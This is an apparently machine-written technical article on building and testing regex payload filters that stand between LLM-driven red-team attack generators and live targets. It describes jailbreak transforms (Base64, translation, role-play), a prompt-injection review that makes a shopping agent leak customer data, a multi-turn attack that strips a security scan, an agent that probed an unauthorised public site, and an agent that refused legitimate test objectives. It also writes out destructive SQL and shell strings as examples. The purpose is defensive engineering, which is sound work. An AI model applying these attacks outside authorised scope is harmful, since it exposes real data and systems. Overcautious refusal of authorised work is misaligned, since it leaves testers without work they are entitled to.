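# Pattern-based payload filters for automated red-team attack generators: building them, knowing their limits and testing them

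## What an attack generator sends and why a filter stands before the target

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Testers have automated parts of this work for decades, and language models that can run tools now let them automate most of the rest, including writing the attacks. An *attack generator* is a program, usually a language-model agent, that writes and sends attacks during an authorised test. A *payload* is the content an attack delivers, such as a database statement, a shell command, a web request or a prompt. The system being attacked is a *live target* if it is running and has data, users or a service that a payload could harm.

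A *payload filter* sits between the attack generator and the live target and either passes or stops each payload. A pattern-based filter compares the payload's text with a short list of fixed strings and regular expressions (patterns that each describe a set of similar strings). A small working example is *SafetyFilter*, part of a proxy that AI agents use to send web requests. It comes with six rules for destructive database statements and five for destructive operating-system commands. If a blocking rule matches, the proxy rejects the request before it reaches the target.

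### One attack, from objective to score

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an attack generator built by their company, Dreadnode. The operator starts by typing an objective in ordinary language. In one example, the operator names Claude Opus 4.6 as the target, sets the goal of making it write a script that steals login keys, and allows five iterations.

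The agent then picks an attack strategy from a catalogue of more than 45 and writes a Python script to carry it out. In this example the strategy is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a second language model drafts candidate prompts, drops the weak ones and improves the rest using the target's replies.

The generator then transforms the prompt. A transform is a function that takes a prompt and returns a changed version, and the catalogue holds more than 450 of them. Some are mechanical, such as Base64, which re-encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Others need a language model to rewrite the prompt, for example by translating it into a language that the target's safety training barely covered or by framing the request as role-play. Red teams use transforms because a model that refuses a request in plain English may accept the same request in one of these forms.

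The script sends the result, the target responds, and a scorer (often another language model) rates from 0 to 1 how fully the response met the objective. After a low score the generator revises the attack and goes round again. The whole loop, with the filter in its place, looks like this:

objective → generation → transformation → **payload filter** → sending → response → scoring → back to generation

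Scoring comes too late to prevent anything, because by then the payload has already landed. Approval of the objective comes too early: the operator approves a sentence, and the generator goes on to write payloads that nobody had seen when the run began, each one shaped by the replies to the last. That leaves the stretch just before sending. (A transform can make a payload unrecognisable, so whether to check before it, after it or both is a real design question, which belongs with the placing of the filter.)

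### Two kinds of target

Some attack generators target ordinary software such as web servers, databases and operating systems. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys about two dozen of them. In HackingBuddyGPT, for instance, a language model issues commands over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. In ARACNE, a single model sends a command to a terminal, reads the output and sends the next one. Whatever text the model produces runs as a command on a real machine unless there is a check in between. In PentestGPT, a person validates each generated action before it runs.

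Other generators attack AI applications, where the payload is language and the harm comes through the application's own tools. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios around 10 open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant, a home-automation system and an agent that operates server clusters. In one scenario, which uses the shopping platform Shopware, the attacker plays a third-party seller who can post a product review. A customer's shopping agent comes across the review while working, and the attacker wants it to email the customer's account and order details to the seller. The payload is a paragraph of prose that need not contain any commands, but if the attack works, the agent sends out real customer data.

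An attacker can reach such an application through planted content or by talking to it directly as a user. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, tested both routes on Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that edit files and run commands. In one direct attack they describe, each of six turns asks for a routine edit to a configuration file, and together the edits remove the security scan from a software build. A filter that checks one payload at a time is likely to miss such an attack.

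Both of these research groups attacked disposable copies. Zhou and colleagues restore the Shopware store from a snapshot between runs, and Mao and colleagues give each attack a fresh sandbox, so if an attack wrecks the target, they only have to reset it. If a test wrecks a company's production shop, even a good backup won't recover the orders that customers placed after the backup ran. If a faithful copy of the system exists, attacking the copy is a better safeguard than any list of patterns. The filter is for tests that have to run on the real system.

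### Proof and damage from the same weakness

Suppose an online shop's code pastes whatever a visitor types into the search box straight into a database statement. A visitor who knows how can then type database commands instead of product names. This weakness is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language most databases use.

A tester who suspects that a shop's search box runs text as database commands can send a payload that makes the database return its version number. If the number appears on the results page, it confirms the weakness without changing any data. A payload that deletes the customer table, if it worked, would prove the same weakness no more convincingly, and the shop would lose its customer records.

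The version query is a *proof payload*, which shows that a weakness exists while changing as little as possible. The deletion is a *destructive payload*, which would delete, corrupt, expose or interrupt something if it succeeded. Testing firms draw a similar line. In Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents*, a statement that reads data is enough to prove SQL injection, so there is no need to delete a table. The framework also lists subtler excesses, such as extracting a whole table where one row would do, or pushing hundreds of payloads through a form that reaches real people. A payload that only reads data can therefore still do harm, and deciding which harms belong on the list takes some thought.

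Sprocket Security calls an instruction to send only proof payloads a behavioural control, and objects that nothing in the execution environment enforces it. The agent may drop the instruction after a model update, in a long context, or because text planted in the target's replies led it to. The alternative is a structural control, which runs as code outside the model. The firm's examples include a blocklist for destructive commands. It claims that agents cannot bypass such controls, which seems right in the sense that the model's arguments don't change what the code does. But a blocklist stops only what its rules match, so an agent can get past it unintentionally by phrasing a deletion in a way that no rule covers.

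### Why moderation and the target's guardrails do other jobs

The general content moderation filters that companies already run on language models can't separate the database payload that the red team wants to send from the one that it must not send. These filters classify text by whether it is harmful, and both payloads are SQL injection attacks. A moderation filter will therefore stop both if it recognises attacks, or pass both if it allows them.

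Dheekonda, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, said that the model behind Dreadnode's agent sometimes refuses to put together a legitimate test because it interprets the operator's objective as harmful. A red team is paid to produce attacks, so its owner needs to know whether a payload does more damage than the proof requires or, in Sprocket Security's phrase, whether the agent did "the right harmful thing, in the right proportion".

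Dev T Y and Nath add a structural reason. They argue that existing guardrails assume a supervising human, single-turn exchanges, trusted input and text-only output. A penetration-testing agent breaks all four assumptions because it runs long campaigns on its own, takes input from systems that may be hostile, and turns its output into commands. They did not measure how often moderation fails on such agents, but the mismatch is clear from the designs they analysed.

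The payload filter belongs to the red team and is separate from the target's own guardrails. Those guardrails, such as a web application firewall (which screens requests arriving at a site) or a detector for malicious prompts, protect the target against everybody. They should stop the version query, and the test is partly meant to find out whether they do, so the payload filter should let the query through.

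If a log doesn't distinguish attacks the filter blocked from attacks the target resisted, the target will appear to have defences it lacks. Zhou and colleagues point out that when an automated test finds no violation, the target may have resisted the attack, or the testing service may have failed to exercise the weakness. With a payload filter in place, the filter may also have blocked the attack. The *SafetyFilter* proxy answers a blocked request with the standard HTTP "forbidden" code. A target might return the same code, so the proxy adds a header that gives the safety filter as the reason.

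### More payloads than a person can read

The simplest safeguard would be to have a person read every payload before it goes out, which is roughly how PentestGPT works. Dreadnode's case study shows why this is hard to do at the speed of a modern generator.

Dheekonda and colleagues ran their agent against Llama Scout, an open-weight language model from Meta, with 68 goals covering harmful content and bias. The agent used three attack strategies and five transform settings, including no transform. In about three hours it completed 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials. A trial is roughly one candidate prompt sent to the target and scored. The operator wrote no code, and the paper describes the role as stating objectives and reviewing results. Help Net Security reports that there was only one operator.

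That comes to a trial every 1.4 seconds. A reviewer who spent half a minute on each would need about 64 hours to review a three-hour run. Reviewing only the 674 attacks wouldn't help much, because each attack is a loop whose later prompts can't be written until the target has answered the earlier ones. Tree of Attacks with Pruning averaged 25.4 trials per goal.

The figures come from a vendor's account of its own product. According to that account, the run was short because it used a small part of the catalogue, and a comprehensive assessment takes days. The goals concerned what Llama Scout might write, and no shop or database was at risk, so the run is evidence about volume but not about how often a generator produces destructive payloads. The argument here rests on volume, and a longer run would produce even more to read.

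The paper's headline success rate of 85% deserves more suspicion. It is the 573 recorded findings divided by the 674 attacks, and 152 of those findings were of low severity, with scores starting at 0.3. Full jailbreaks, where the model complied outright, numbered 401, or 59.5% of attacks. Automated scores are an imprecise guide, which is another reason not to rely on the scoring stage to protect a live target.

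People remain part of the process. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, an early-version governance standard from a long-established software-security foundation, requires a human decision before any irreversible action. Someone or something must first find the few irreversible actions among several thousand payloads, and a pattern filter can do part of that sorting almost instantly.

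### Blocklists, allowlists and two kinds of error

A *pattern rule* is a single test in such a filter, either a string or a regular expression. A *blocklist* stops whatever matches its rules and lets everything else through, while an *allowlist* lets through only what matches. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) calls for a blocklist of destructive commands that the agent cannot bypass, while OWASP requires an allowlist of actions, enforced outside the model. The two can be used together. An allowlist suits things that a tester can list in advance, such as the permitted tools. It suits payloads badly, because an attack generator is meant to produce inputs that nobody thought to list.

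The main alternative to pattern rules is a *classifier*, a trained or prompted model that judges whether a payload or action is harmful. A classifier is slower and less predictable than a pattern rule, but it can take meaning and context into account instead of only matching characters.

Any of these can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a destructive payload that the filter lets through. For example, the shop might have a web address that clears the whole catalogue when called. A request to that address contains no database statement, so a blocklist made up only of database rules lets it through. The documentation for *SafetyFilter* shows how to add a custom rule for such an address, but somebody has to know that the address exists. A *false block* is an acceptable payload that the filter stops. For example, a rule that matches the words DROP TABLE will stop a tester from asking the shop's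 chatbot what that database command does.

If the filter misses a dangerous payload, a live service can go down within seconds, and everyone notices. Blocking a harmless payload loses only one test, usually without anyone noticing. But when enough of these false blocks pile up in one area, the final report lists a part of the system as safe even though no attack reached it.

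## Deciding which harms the filter must stop

A payload filter reads text, so it can prevent only harms that can be recognized from that text. The filter's designer first lists the effects that the owner will not accept on the live target, then asks of each effect whether a person could recognize it from a single payload, knowing nothing else about the test. The designer writes pattern rules for the effects that pass this test and leaves the rest to other controls, such as a limit on how fast the generator may send requests.

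An existing agent's blocklist may protect a different machine from the one this filter must protect, so copying it isn't a safe shortcut. Nous Research's *Security* describes the checks in Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent that runs commands for its user. Hermes skips its dangerous-command checks when it runs inside a container (a walled-off environment on the host computer), because a command in there can't harm the host. This is sensible for Hermes, but an attack generator in a secure container can still send a payload that deletes a customer table somewhere else.

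### Listing the effects

The agreed terms of the test, known as the rules of engagement, are a good place to start. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, the standard terms of the security firm Praetorian, prohibits brute-force password attacks, denial-of-service attacks, untested tools and high-risk work without the client's collaboration. Denial of service (making a system unavailable) is an effect, but brute force (guessing passwords in bulk) is a method, presumably banned because it can lock accounts or overload the login page. Those effects belong on the list of harms, since an agent can lock a customer out with a few wrong guesses, which a tester wouldn't call brute force.

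OWASP's *APTS* (the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard) gives a more systematic way to draw up the list. OWASP classes it as an incubator project, and it is still at version 0.1.0, dated April 2026. Its 173 requirements cover eight domains, including scope enforcement, safety controls and human oversight. They are sorted into three cumulative tiers: the first has 72 requirements, the second adds 85 and the third adds 16. Nobody certifies compliance and a company may assess its own platform, so the reliability of a claim to meet the standard depends on the assessment behind it.

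Requirement SC-001, in the first tier, covers how to classify impact. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, an advisory guide to this part of the standard, recommends using four or five tiers of impact, from informational to critical, and classifying each technique before the agent uses it. The accompanying scores cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is useful in itself to go through those three headings with the shop's owner, asking who could see data that they shouldn't, what could change and what could stop working.

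The scores need more caution. In one of the guide's examples, an SQL injection slows a payment database for 15 minutes and is scored 2 for confidentiality, 9 for integrity and 7 for availability. A slowdown is an availability problem, and the example mentions no altered data, so the 9 for integrity is hard to explain. A plain list of effects is more useful than the scores for choosing filter rules.

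### Seven harms to a web shop

Suppose the target is a live web shop with a customer database and a newsletter, and that another company processes its card payments. The owner has authorised attacks on the shop alone. Besides pattern rules, the red team has five controls available:

- A rate limit caps how many requests the generator sends in a given time.
- A network scope check compares each destination with the list of authorised systems.
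- A restricted account is a login that lacks permission to use the harmful function.
- A staging copy is a duplicate of the shop that no customer uses.
- Human approval means that a person decides before the payload goes out.

| Unacceptable effect | Does one payload's text show it? | Main control | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database table | Usually: the statement names the operation | Pattern rule | Staging copy |
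| Wiping a disk | Usually: the command names the operation | Pattern rule | Staging copy |
| Shutting the server down | Sometimes: a shutdown command does, but a malformed request that crashes the server may not | Pattern rule for known commands | Staging copy for tests likely to cause a crash |
| Emailing every customer | Rarely: the request looks like any other form submission | Restricted account | Human approval |
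| Overloading the site | Rarely: each request may be harmless alone | Rate limit | Automatic halt when the shop slows down |
| Contacting a third party's server | Partly: the address shows, but not whether its owner agreed | Network scope check | Pattern rule for addresses inside payloads |
| Copying out customer records | Partly: one query may read the whole table, or thousands may read a row each | Human approval for queries on customer data | Running total of records read; staging copy with invented customers |

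Pattern rules are best suited to stopping table deletion and disk wiping, because operations this drastic usually have names that the payload has to use. The filter will also have less to block if the generator aims for proof payloads in the first place. AWS instructs its penetration-testing product, AWS Security Agent, to use payloads with minimal impact, such as a version query for SQL injection. But this is still an instruction to a model, so it has the weakness that Sprocket Security pointed out in such controls. Pattern rules are needed in case the model doesn't follow the instruction.

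Giving the tester a restricted account, as a second defence for the database, does very little against SQL injection. AWS encourages customers to create new credentials with suitably narrow permissions for each test, but an injected statement runs under the shop's own database login, whatever account the tester used to reach the search box. The owner could narrow that login's permissions too, and probably should, although the test would then run on a slightly different configuration of the shop.

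A restricted account helps most with the newsletter. If the agent is testing the staff area, the owner can give it a staff login that can't send mailings. A pattern rule that blocks the web address for sending the newsletter would miss a forgotten second route to the same function, but the restricted login would still prevent the mailing, provided that route checks permissions.

Some harms get past all of these controls because the request that causes them is entirely normal. For example, a test order with a valid address might cause the warehouse to ship real goods. AWS warns that "unintentional or non-obvious business logic interactions" can occur despite its guardrails, so it always recommends testing a pre-production environment.

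### Where the payload goes

A request that is harmless in the lab becomes unauthorised testing if it goes to somebody else's server. Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, saw this happen in an experiment at home. He installed an isolated copy of OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable application for security training, and asked an agent to understand its attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in. The agent could look up domain names, send web requests, scan ports and search for content. It probed the public Juice Shop site instead of the copy in the lab.

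By Buchanan's account, the agent had no information showing that he meant only one of the two sites. A payload filter could not have detected the mistake, because the same requests would have been fine if sent to the lab. Buchanan solved the problem by restricting the agent to the lab's range of IP addresses.

Scope checks vary in strictness. AWS makes customers prove that they control a target, for example by adding a record to its domain settings, and then blocks requests to unapproved addresses at the network level. Praetorian's *Scanning Policy* describes a blocklist. The firm's software compares each scanning job's target, not its payload, with a fixed set of regular expressions before the job enters the queue. Praetorian's rules of engagement also put every asset in scope unless the client excludes it. That suits a client who wants the testers to find forgotten internal systems, but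 the client has to remember every system that the testers mustn't touch. An allowlist of destinations is safer for a shop that relies on other companies' servers.

OWASP's requirement SE-009, "Hard Deny Lists and Critical Asset Protection", most likely calls for lists of systems that the agent must never touch, such as the payment company's servers, rather than lists of forbidden strings. OWASP places it under scope enforcement, alongside requirements on IP ranges and domain names, and the second half of the title concerns assets. A payload filter may therefore not satisfy the requirement.

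Pattern rules can catch some unauthorised requests that a network check at the red team's end would miss. Some payloads exploit server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an attacker make the shop's server send a request of its own. That request leaves from the shop, so it never passes through the red team's network, but its destination often appears in the original payload, where a rule can compare it with the authorised list. This restricts the tester little, because getting the shop to contact a server that the red team runs is enough to prove the weakness.

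### How many payloads arrive

Overload usually comes from the number of requests, which can't be limited by a rule that checks one payload at a time. OWASP's requirement SC-004 addresses this by limiting rate, bandwidth and payload size. The guide suggests starting values of 100 requests per second and 50 simultaneous connections per host for low-impact actions, and 10 requests per second and 5 connections for critical ones. A small shop may need lower limits, and the guide tells operators to adjust them to what the target can handle.

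The payload limits in SC-004 restrict size, not content. The guide sets them from 100 kilobytes for low-impact actions to 500 megabytes for critical ones. `DROP TABLE customers;` is 21 characters long, far below even the smallest limit. A platform could therefore follow the guide on SC-004 fully and still have no filter for destructive statements.

Operators can also measure the harm directly. The guide suggests checking critical systems every 30 seconds, escalating if a response takes more than twice its normal time, and ending the test if the error rate stays above 10% for a minute. These checks work whatever the payload looks like, but only after the shop has started to slow down or return errors. They are a useful backstop for the occasional single request that overloads a server, such as a search that forces the database to compare every product with every order.

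Extraction of customer records is harder to pin down, because reading one record may be a reasonable proof and reading thousands is a data breach. If the agent reads them one at a time, every payload looks like a proof payload. A running total is needed, and the OWASP guide has a formula for one, under which the risk from each action fades with time:

current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of hours since the action, and λ sets how fast the risk fades. The guide recommends λ = 0.1 for standard tests and 0.05 for sensitive environments, so a score halves in about 7 hours or 14 hours, respectively. Suppose the red team counts each customer record as 1 point and halts the test at 20. An agent that reads 20 records in quick succession reaches the limit, and pausing for an hour before reaching it would reduce the score built up so far by less than 10%.

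The guide's scheme also resets the total to zero after four hours without new risk, which is its weaker part. Without the reset, the formula with λ = 0.1 would leave 67% of the score after four hours. An agent that reads 19 records and then adds no risk for four hours can read another 19. For personal data, counting every record read during the whole test would be better.

### Stop, hold or log

Once a harm has a pattern rule, someone must decide what happens when a payload matches it. The filter can block the payload with no override, hold it until a person approves it, or send it and log it.

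How the filter should treat a payload usually depends on whether the owner can undo its effect, and on how the harm compares with what testers would lose by not sending it. Deleting the customer table does serious, permanent harm, and testers lose nothing by leaving it out, so the filter should always stop it. An email to a single employee can't be taken back either, but it does little harm and may be the only way to show that an attacker can send mail from the shop, so it should wait for approval. A payload that changes a product's price should also wait for approval, because a real customer might buy at the wrong price before the owner changes it back. A query that lists the names of the database's tables changes nothing, so the filter only needs to log it.

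An action should count as reversible only if somebody has tried undoing it. The OWASP guide tells operators to record the system's state before and after each reversible action and to rehearse the rollback on a staging copy. It also warns them not to assume that every action is reversible, and cites data deletion as an exception.

CodeWall's *Guardrails* documents a similar division in a commercial penetration-testing product. CodeWall blocks fork bombs (commands that copy themselves until the machine runs out of resources), disk wiping and other destructive operations regardless of approval. Operations in a second tier pause the test until the customer decides. These include password-guessing tools, aggressive port scans and the exploitation options of sqlmap, a tool that automates SQL injection. Customers can add their own patterns to either tier.

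However, the approval tier is off by default. With the default settings, only the always-blocked list applies, so an sqlmap exploit that would otherwise wait for approval runs without it. CodeWall says an independent certification scheme has tested its safety controls, including the prevention of destructive actions, but its page gives no figures for how many destructive commands the tiers catch.

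Hermes Agent also has a blocklist that nobody can override. It blocks commands that wipe the root of the file system, format the live disk or run a fork bomb, even if the user has switched off approval prompts or clicked "allow always". Nous Research advises anyone who needs such a command to run it outside the agent. The lack of an override is tolerable only because the list is short and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to run the commands on it.

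Hermes's approval list includes commands that delete a database table, delete rows without specifying which ones, or stop system services. A developer may have good reason to run any of these on their own machine, but a red team has none on a live shop and should move all three to the always-stopped list. If the team copied Hermes's tiers unchanged, one mistaken click could delete the customer table.

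Approval also takes up people's time. The Dreadnode run against Llama Scout made 7,727 trials in about three hours. If the rules had held 1% of them for approval, a reviewer would have had to decide on one every 2.3 minutes. People who face that many prompts start to approve them by habit. Nous Research seems to have anticipated this in a feature that suggests commands to allow permanently, based on a user's past approvals. It never suggests recursive deletions or dropping tables, even if the user has approved them a hundred times.

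A held payload also needs a deadline, and silence should count as a refusal. Hermes waits five minutes by default and then denies the command. When CodeWall pauses a test between phases for approval, it cancels the run after 24 hours without a response. The OWASP guide suggests 15 minutes for medium-impact actions and 30 for high-impact ones. Praetorian's terms give the client two business days to respond, which suits a planned exercise with human testers. If an attack generator had to wait two days in the middle of an exchange, its login session would probably expire and the approved payload would no longer be useful.

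The reviewer must see what they are approving. The confirmation feature in Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, pauses before a chosen function and shows the function's name and the values the agent would pass to it. For an attack payload, the equivalent is to show the exact text to be sent and its destination, with a readable version if a transform has encoded the text.

Holding a payload for approval meets OWASP's requirement for a human decision before irreversible actions (HO-010) if the reviewer can refuse it. Blocking the payload outright is stricter, and is right where the team has already decided that no test could justify its effect. The title of the OWASP guide's escalation requirement, SC-006, runs from "Automated" through "Approval" to "Prohibited", but the guide's workflow lets even critical actions proceed with a senior person's approval and a live confirmation.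 A red team that follows the guide should therefore add the prohibition itself.

The filter should block a plainly destructive payload such as `DROP TABLE customers;` rather than log it and send it anyway. There is a reasonable case for making every rule log without blocking by default. GCVE's *CWE 184*, an entry in a catalogue of common software weaknesses, advises developers to use lists of forbidden input only to detect suspicious activity, because a list can't cover all the ways to encode the same character. It recommends lists of permitted input for protection. But that advice is for programs that receive input from strangers, some of whom are trying to get past the list. An attack generator is usually built to get past the target's defences, not its own team's, so many of its destructive payloads will be in a plain form that a list can catch.

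The advice fits rules whose effect on the test is still unknown. Suppose the team wants to hold every payload containing the word "refund", in case the agent triggers real repayments. If the target is a shop, that word could appear in hundreds of harmless messages to the customer-service chatbot. The team can find out how many payloads the rule would hold by running it on those from an earlier test on a staging copy, or by logging its matches during a new staging test. The team can then narrow the rule to requests that issue a refund before letting it interrupt a test on the live shop.

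## Writing the patterns

A pattern rule turns a decision such as "never delete a table" into something that software can match. The usual notation is the regular expression. Most characters in one stand for themselves, but a few have special meanings:

- `\s` matches one whitespace character, such as a space, a tab or a line break.
- `\w` matches one letter, digit or underscore.
- `+` means one or more of the item before it, `*` means any number including none, and `?` makes the item optional.
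- `\b` matches the edge of a word without using up a character.
- `$` matches the end of the text.
- `(?i)` at the start makes the whole pattern ignore the difference between capitals and small letters.

The matching software, called the engine, tries to fit the pattern to the text starting at the first character. If that fails, it moves along one character and tries again, until it finds a match or runs out of text. It only compares characters, so it can't distinguish a database command from a complaint about furniture if both contain the words in the pattern.

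### Building a rule for DROP TABLE

Suppose the team wants to stop payloads that delete a table from the shop's database. The simplest rule is a fixed string, which the team can extend in stages.

| Stage | Rule | Harmful payload gained | Harmless text stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | `DROP TABLE` | `DROP TABLE customers;` | "Our developer ran DROP TABLE by mistake. Can you restore our orders?" |
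| Any case | `(?i)drop table` | `drop table customers;` | "Where can I drop table legs for recycling?" |
| Any whitespace | `(?i)drop\s+table` | `DROP` on one line and `TABLE customers;` on the next | The heading "Price drop" with "Table lamps" on the line below |
| Whole words | `(?i)\bdrop\s+table\b` | None | "Please drop table 4 from our booking." |
| More fields | The same pattern, applied to the web address as well as the body | The statement in a search box that puts its contents in the address | A search of the help pages for "drop table" |

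The second and third stages are necessary because SQL ignores the case of its commands and the amount of whitespace between them. The word boundaries can only narrow a rule, so they don't catch any more harmful payloads. They let through harmless text such as "raindrop tablecloth", which the two rules before them would block.

The team could also require a semicolon after the table's name, which would exclude most of the furniture messages. But databases often run a final statement without a semicolon, so the narrower rule would miss real deletions.

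The last stage is choosing which parts of a request the rule inspects. A web request has an address, a set of headers (labelled lines with details such as the browser's name) and often a body, which holds the contents of a form. In the sample configuration for *SafetyFilter*, the DROP rule inspects the body and the address but not the headers. Some shops record the browser's name in a database, so a payload can also get in through that header.

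If the rule also checks headers, the filter could block a request because of the previous page's address, which browsers usually send in a header. For example, if a tester has just searched the help pages for "drop table", the filter could block the next request as well, whatever it contains.

The rule can also miss a statement that no one has tried to disguise. A web address can't contain a space, so `DROP TABLE` appears there as `DROP%20TABLE` or `DROP+TABLE`. Neither `%20` nor a plus sign counts as whitespace, so the pattern fails on an ordinary search request unless the filter decodes the address first.

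### The eleven built-in rules

yorishiro-proxy, the proxy that contains *SafetyFilter*, comes with rules for these operations:

| Rule | What it recognises |
|---|---|
| DROP | Removal of a table, database, index, view (a saved query) or schema (a named group of tables) |
| TRUNCATE TABLE | Emptying a table but keeping its structure |
| DELETE without WHERE | Deleting rows without specifying which |
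| UPDATE with WHERE 1=1 | Changing every row, by means of a condition that is always true |
| ALTER TABLE with DROP | Removing part of a table, such as a column |
| `xp_` procedures | Calls to a family of built-in procedures in Microsoft SQL Server, one of which runs operating-system commands |
| `rm -rf` | Deleting a Unix folder and everything in it without asking |
| `shutdown`, `reboot`, `halt`, `poweroff` | Stopping or restarting the machine |
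| `mkfs` | Creating a new file system, which makes a disk's existing contents inaccessible |
| `dd if=` | Copying raw data, which can overwrite a disk |
| Windows `format` | Formatting a drive |

The documentation lists the operations but not the expressions used to match them, so a team has to test which spellings each rule matches. The rules may also have gaps, since the list omits an UPDATE with no WHERE clause, which changes every row, and a DELETE with WHERE 1=1, which removes every row. A team adopting these rules should test both.

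Other rules look too broad. SQL Server's `xp_msver` procedure only returns version information, so a rule that blocks all names starting with `xp_` would block a harmless proof payload. If the shop sells routers and the operating-system rules match single words such as `reboot`, a customer's question about whether to reboot a router could trigger them.

Whether a TRUNCATE pattern should require the word TABLE depends on the target. *guardrail*, an open-source set of command rules, uses `(?i)\bTRUNCATE\s+(TABLE\s+)?\w`. The question mark makes TABLE optional, because some databases accept `TRUNCATE logs`. A rule that required TABLE would miss that statement, but *guardrail*'s version also blocks "please truncate long product names".

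The `dd` rule checks `if=`, which names what `dd` reads, but the damage depends on `of=`, which names what it writes to. The rule in grith's *Destructive action*, part of the documentation for another command checker, checks the destination instead. It does not flag `dd of=/dev/null`, because anything written there is discarded.

### Detecting a missing WHERE

In SQL, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 5` removes one customer and `DELETE FROM customers` removes them all. A rule that catches only the second statement has to detect that the `WHERE` clause is missing, which is awkward because patterns describe what text contains.

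*guardrail* does it by requiring the text to end soon after the table's name:

`(?i)\bDELETE\s+FROM\s+\w+\s*[;'")\s]*$`

The square brackets list the characters that may follow the table name: semicolons, quotation marks, closing brackets and whitespace. If a WHERE comes next, the pattern can't reach the end of the text, so it doesn't match. The rule comes with one command that it must block, `psql -c 'DELETE FROM users'`, and one that it must allow, which adds `WHERE id = 5`. It handles both, but it misses the deletion if another statement follows in the same payload.

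The other method is a negative lookahead, written `(?!...)`, which succeeds only if the text ahead does not match the pattern inside it:

`(?i)\bdelete\s+from\b(?![^;]*\bwhere\b)`

Here `[^;]*` matches any run of characters other than a semicolon, so the search for WHERE stays within one statement. hoop.dev's *guardrails configuration*, documentation for a gateway that checks database queries, recommends this construction because it works across line breaks and in scripts with several statements.

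A WHERE anywhere in the statement satisfies the lookahead, even one in a nested query. hoop.dev describes the same problem with rules that require a LIMIT (a cap on the number of rows). A LIMIT in a nested query satisfies the rule while the outer query remains unlimited. It adds that no regular expression can distinguish a nested LIMIT from an outer one, which is true of ordinary expressions because they can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth.

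The rule also gives wrong results on ordinary English. It would block a customer's question to the chatbot, "How do I delete from my basket?", but allow it if the customer added "and where is my order?"

A real WHERE clause may not limit the damage either. sysdesign-wiki, a wiki on software design, gives the example of `DELETE FROM users WHERE id IS NOT NULL`. Every user has an id, so the statement empties the table. The team could add a rule for that condition, as yorishiro-proxy does for 1=1, but an unlimited number of other conditions could do the same. Some match every row only because of what the table contains, which nobody can tell from the payload alone. For example, `WHERE price > 0` deletes every product if none are free.

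An SQL injection payload can delete data without containing the word DELETE. Suppose an online shop's "remove from basket" button runs `DELETE FROM basket_items WHERE id =` followed by a number from the request. If a tester sends `1 OR 1=1` instead of the number, the condition is true for every row and the shop empties every customer's basket. But `1=1` is also one of the most common ways to test for SQL injection, so blocking it everywhere would severely limit the test. It makes more sense to allow it on pages that only read data, such as search, and hold it for approval everywhere else.

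The red team has little reason to delete anything from a live shop, so it can block every `DELETE FROM`, which is easier than detecting a missing WHERE. To avoid blocking customers' questions about their baskets, the rule can skip messages to the chatbot, unless the chatbot can run database statements itself.

### When a pattern takes too long

Lookaheads also restrict the choice of engine. Many engines backtrack, which means that when one way of fitting the pattern fails, they go back and try another. A badly written pattern can give them a huge number of ways to try.

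The standard example is `(a+)+$`, which looks for one or more groups of the letter a at the end of the text. If the text is a run of n a's followed by an exclamation mark, the match must fail, but a simple backtracking engine first tries every way to divide the run into groups. The whole run can be divided in 2^(n−1) ways, which is about 537 million for 30 letters, and each extra letter doubles the number.

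It is easy to write a pattern that backtracks heavily by accident. In *guardrail*'s DELETE rule, `\s*` comes just before a character set that also includes whitespace, so either part can match a space. If a table's name is followed by n spaces and then a letter, a backtracking engine takes roughly n²/2 steps to find that the rule doesn't match, or about 50 million steps for 10,000 spaces. An attack generator could easily send such a payload, since testers often use long runs of padding to see how an application handles oversized input.

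Linear-time engines, such as Google's RE2, avoid the problem. They read each character once and keep a list of every place in the pattern the match could have reached, so matching time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The tradeoff is that they don't support lookaheads or backreferences (which require one part of the text to repeat an earlier part).

hoop.dev has a tool for writing and testing rules that uses RE2, because both of the company's own engines accept that subset. The lookahead rule for DELETE can't run there. Where lookaheads do run, hoop.dev warns that the check can exceed its time limit on very long scripts, in which case the gateway blocks the query. It advises starting such rules with `\A`, which matches only at the beginning of the text and so saves the engine from trying again at every character.

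A red team can get the same result without a lookahead by checking for the missing WHERE in ordinary code. The filter splits the payload at its semicolons, then blocks any piece that matches a pattern for DELETE FROM but not a second pattern for WHERE. Both patterns run in a linear-time engine, so padding can no longer stall the filter. The nested WHERE and the always-true condition still get through.

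### Normalisation

Normalisation lets the filter catch `DROP%20TABLE`. The filter copies the payload, converts the copy to a standard form and applies the rules to it. It should send the original unchanged, because altering the payload would change the test.

The order of the conversions matters. An example is *safety/guard.ts*, the command checker in a hobby plug-in for LM Studio, a program that runs language models on a personal computer. It replaces each run of whitespace with a single space, trims the ends, lowercases the text and then removes a leading `sudo` or `doas`, which run a command with administrator rights. Trimming has to come before this last step, which matches those words only at the very start of the text and would miss them after a space.

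The filter has to decode web payloads before normalizing them. It can't normalize whitespace until it has decoded `%20` to a space, and it has to decode Base64 before lowercasing the text, because Base64 is case-sensitive.

Choosing how many times to decode is harder, because an application may decode the same text more than once. A filter that decodes fewer times than the target can miss a statement that the target will run, while extra decoding may block text that the target would never have treated as a statement. Whoever writes the filter can rarely know the right number, so it is safer to check the raw payload and the result of each decoding, up to a fixed number, and block if any version matches.

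A filter can convert Base64 back into text, but no set of conversions can reliably recover an English instruction from a translation or a role-play. The generator has the original text, so a filter placed where it can read that text before it is transformed can check it as well.

A comment in *safety/guard.ts* calls the filter "a best-effort safety net, not a security boundary", because the real protection is the container the commands run in, which a live shop doesn't have.

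### Parsing instead of matching

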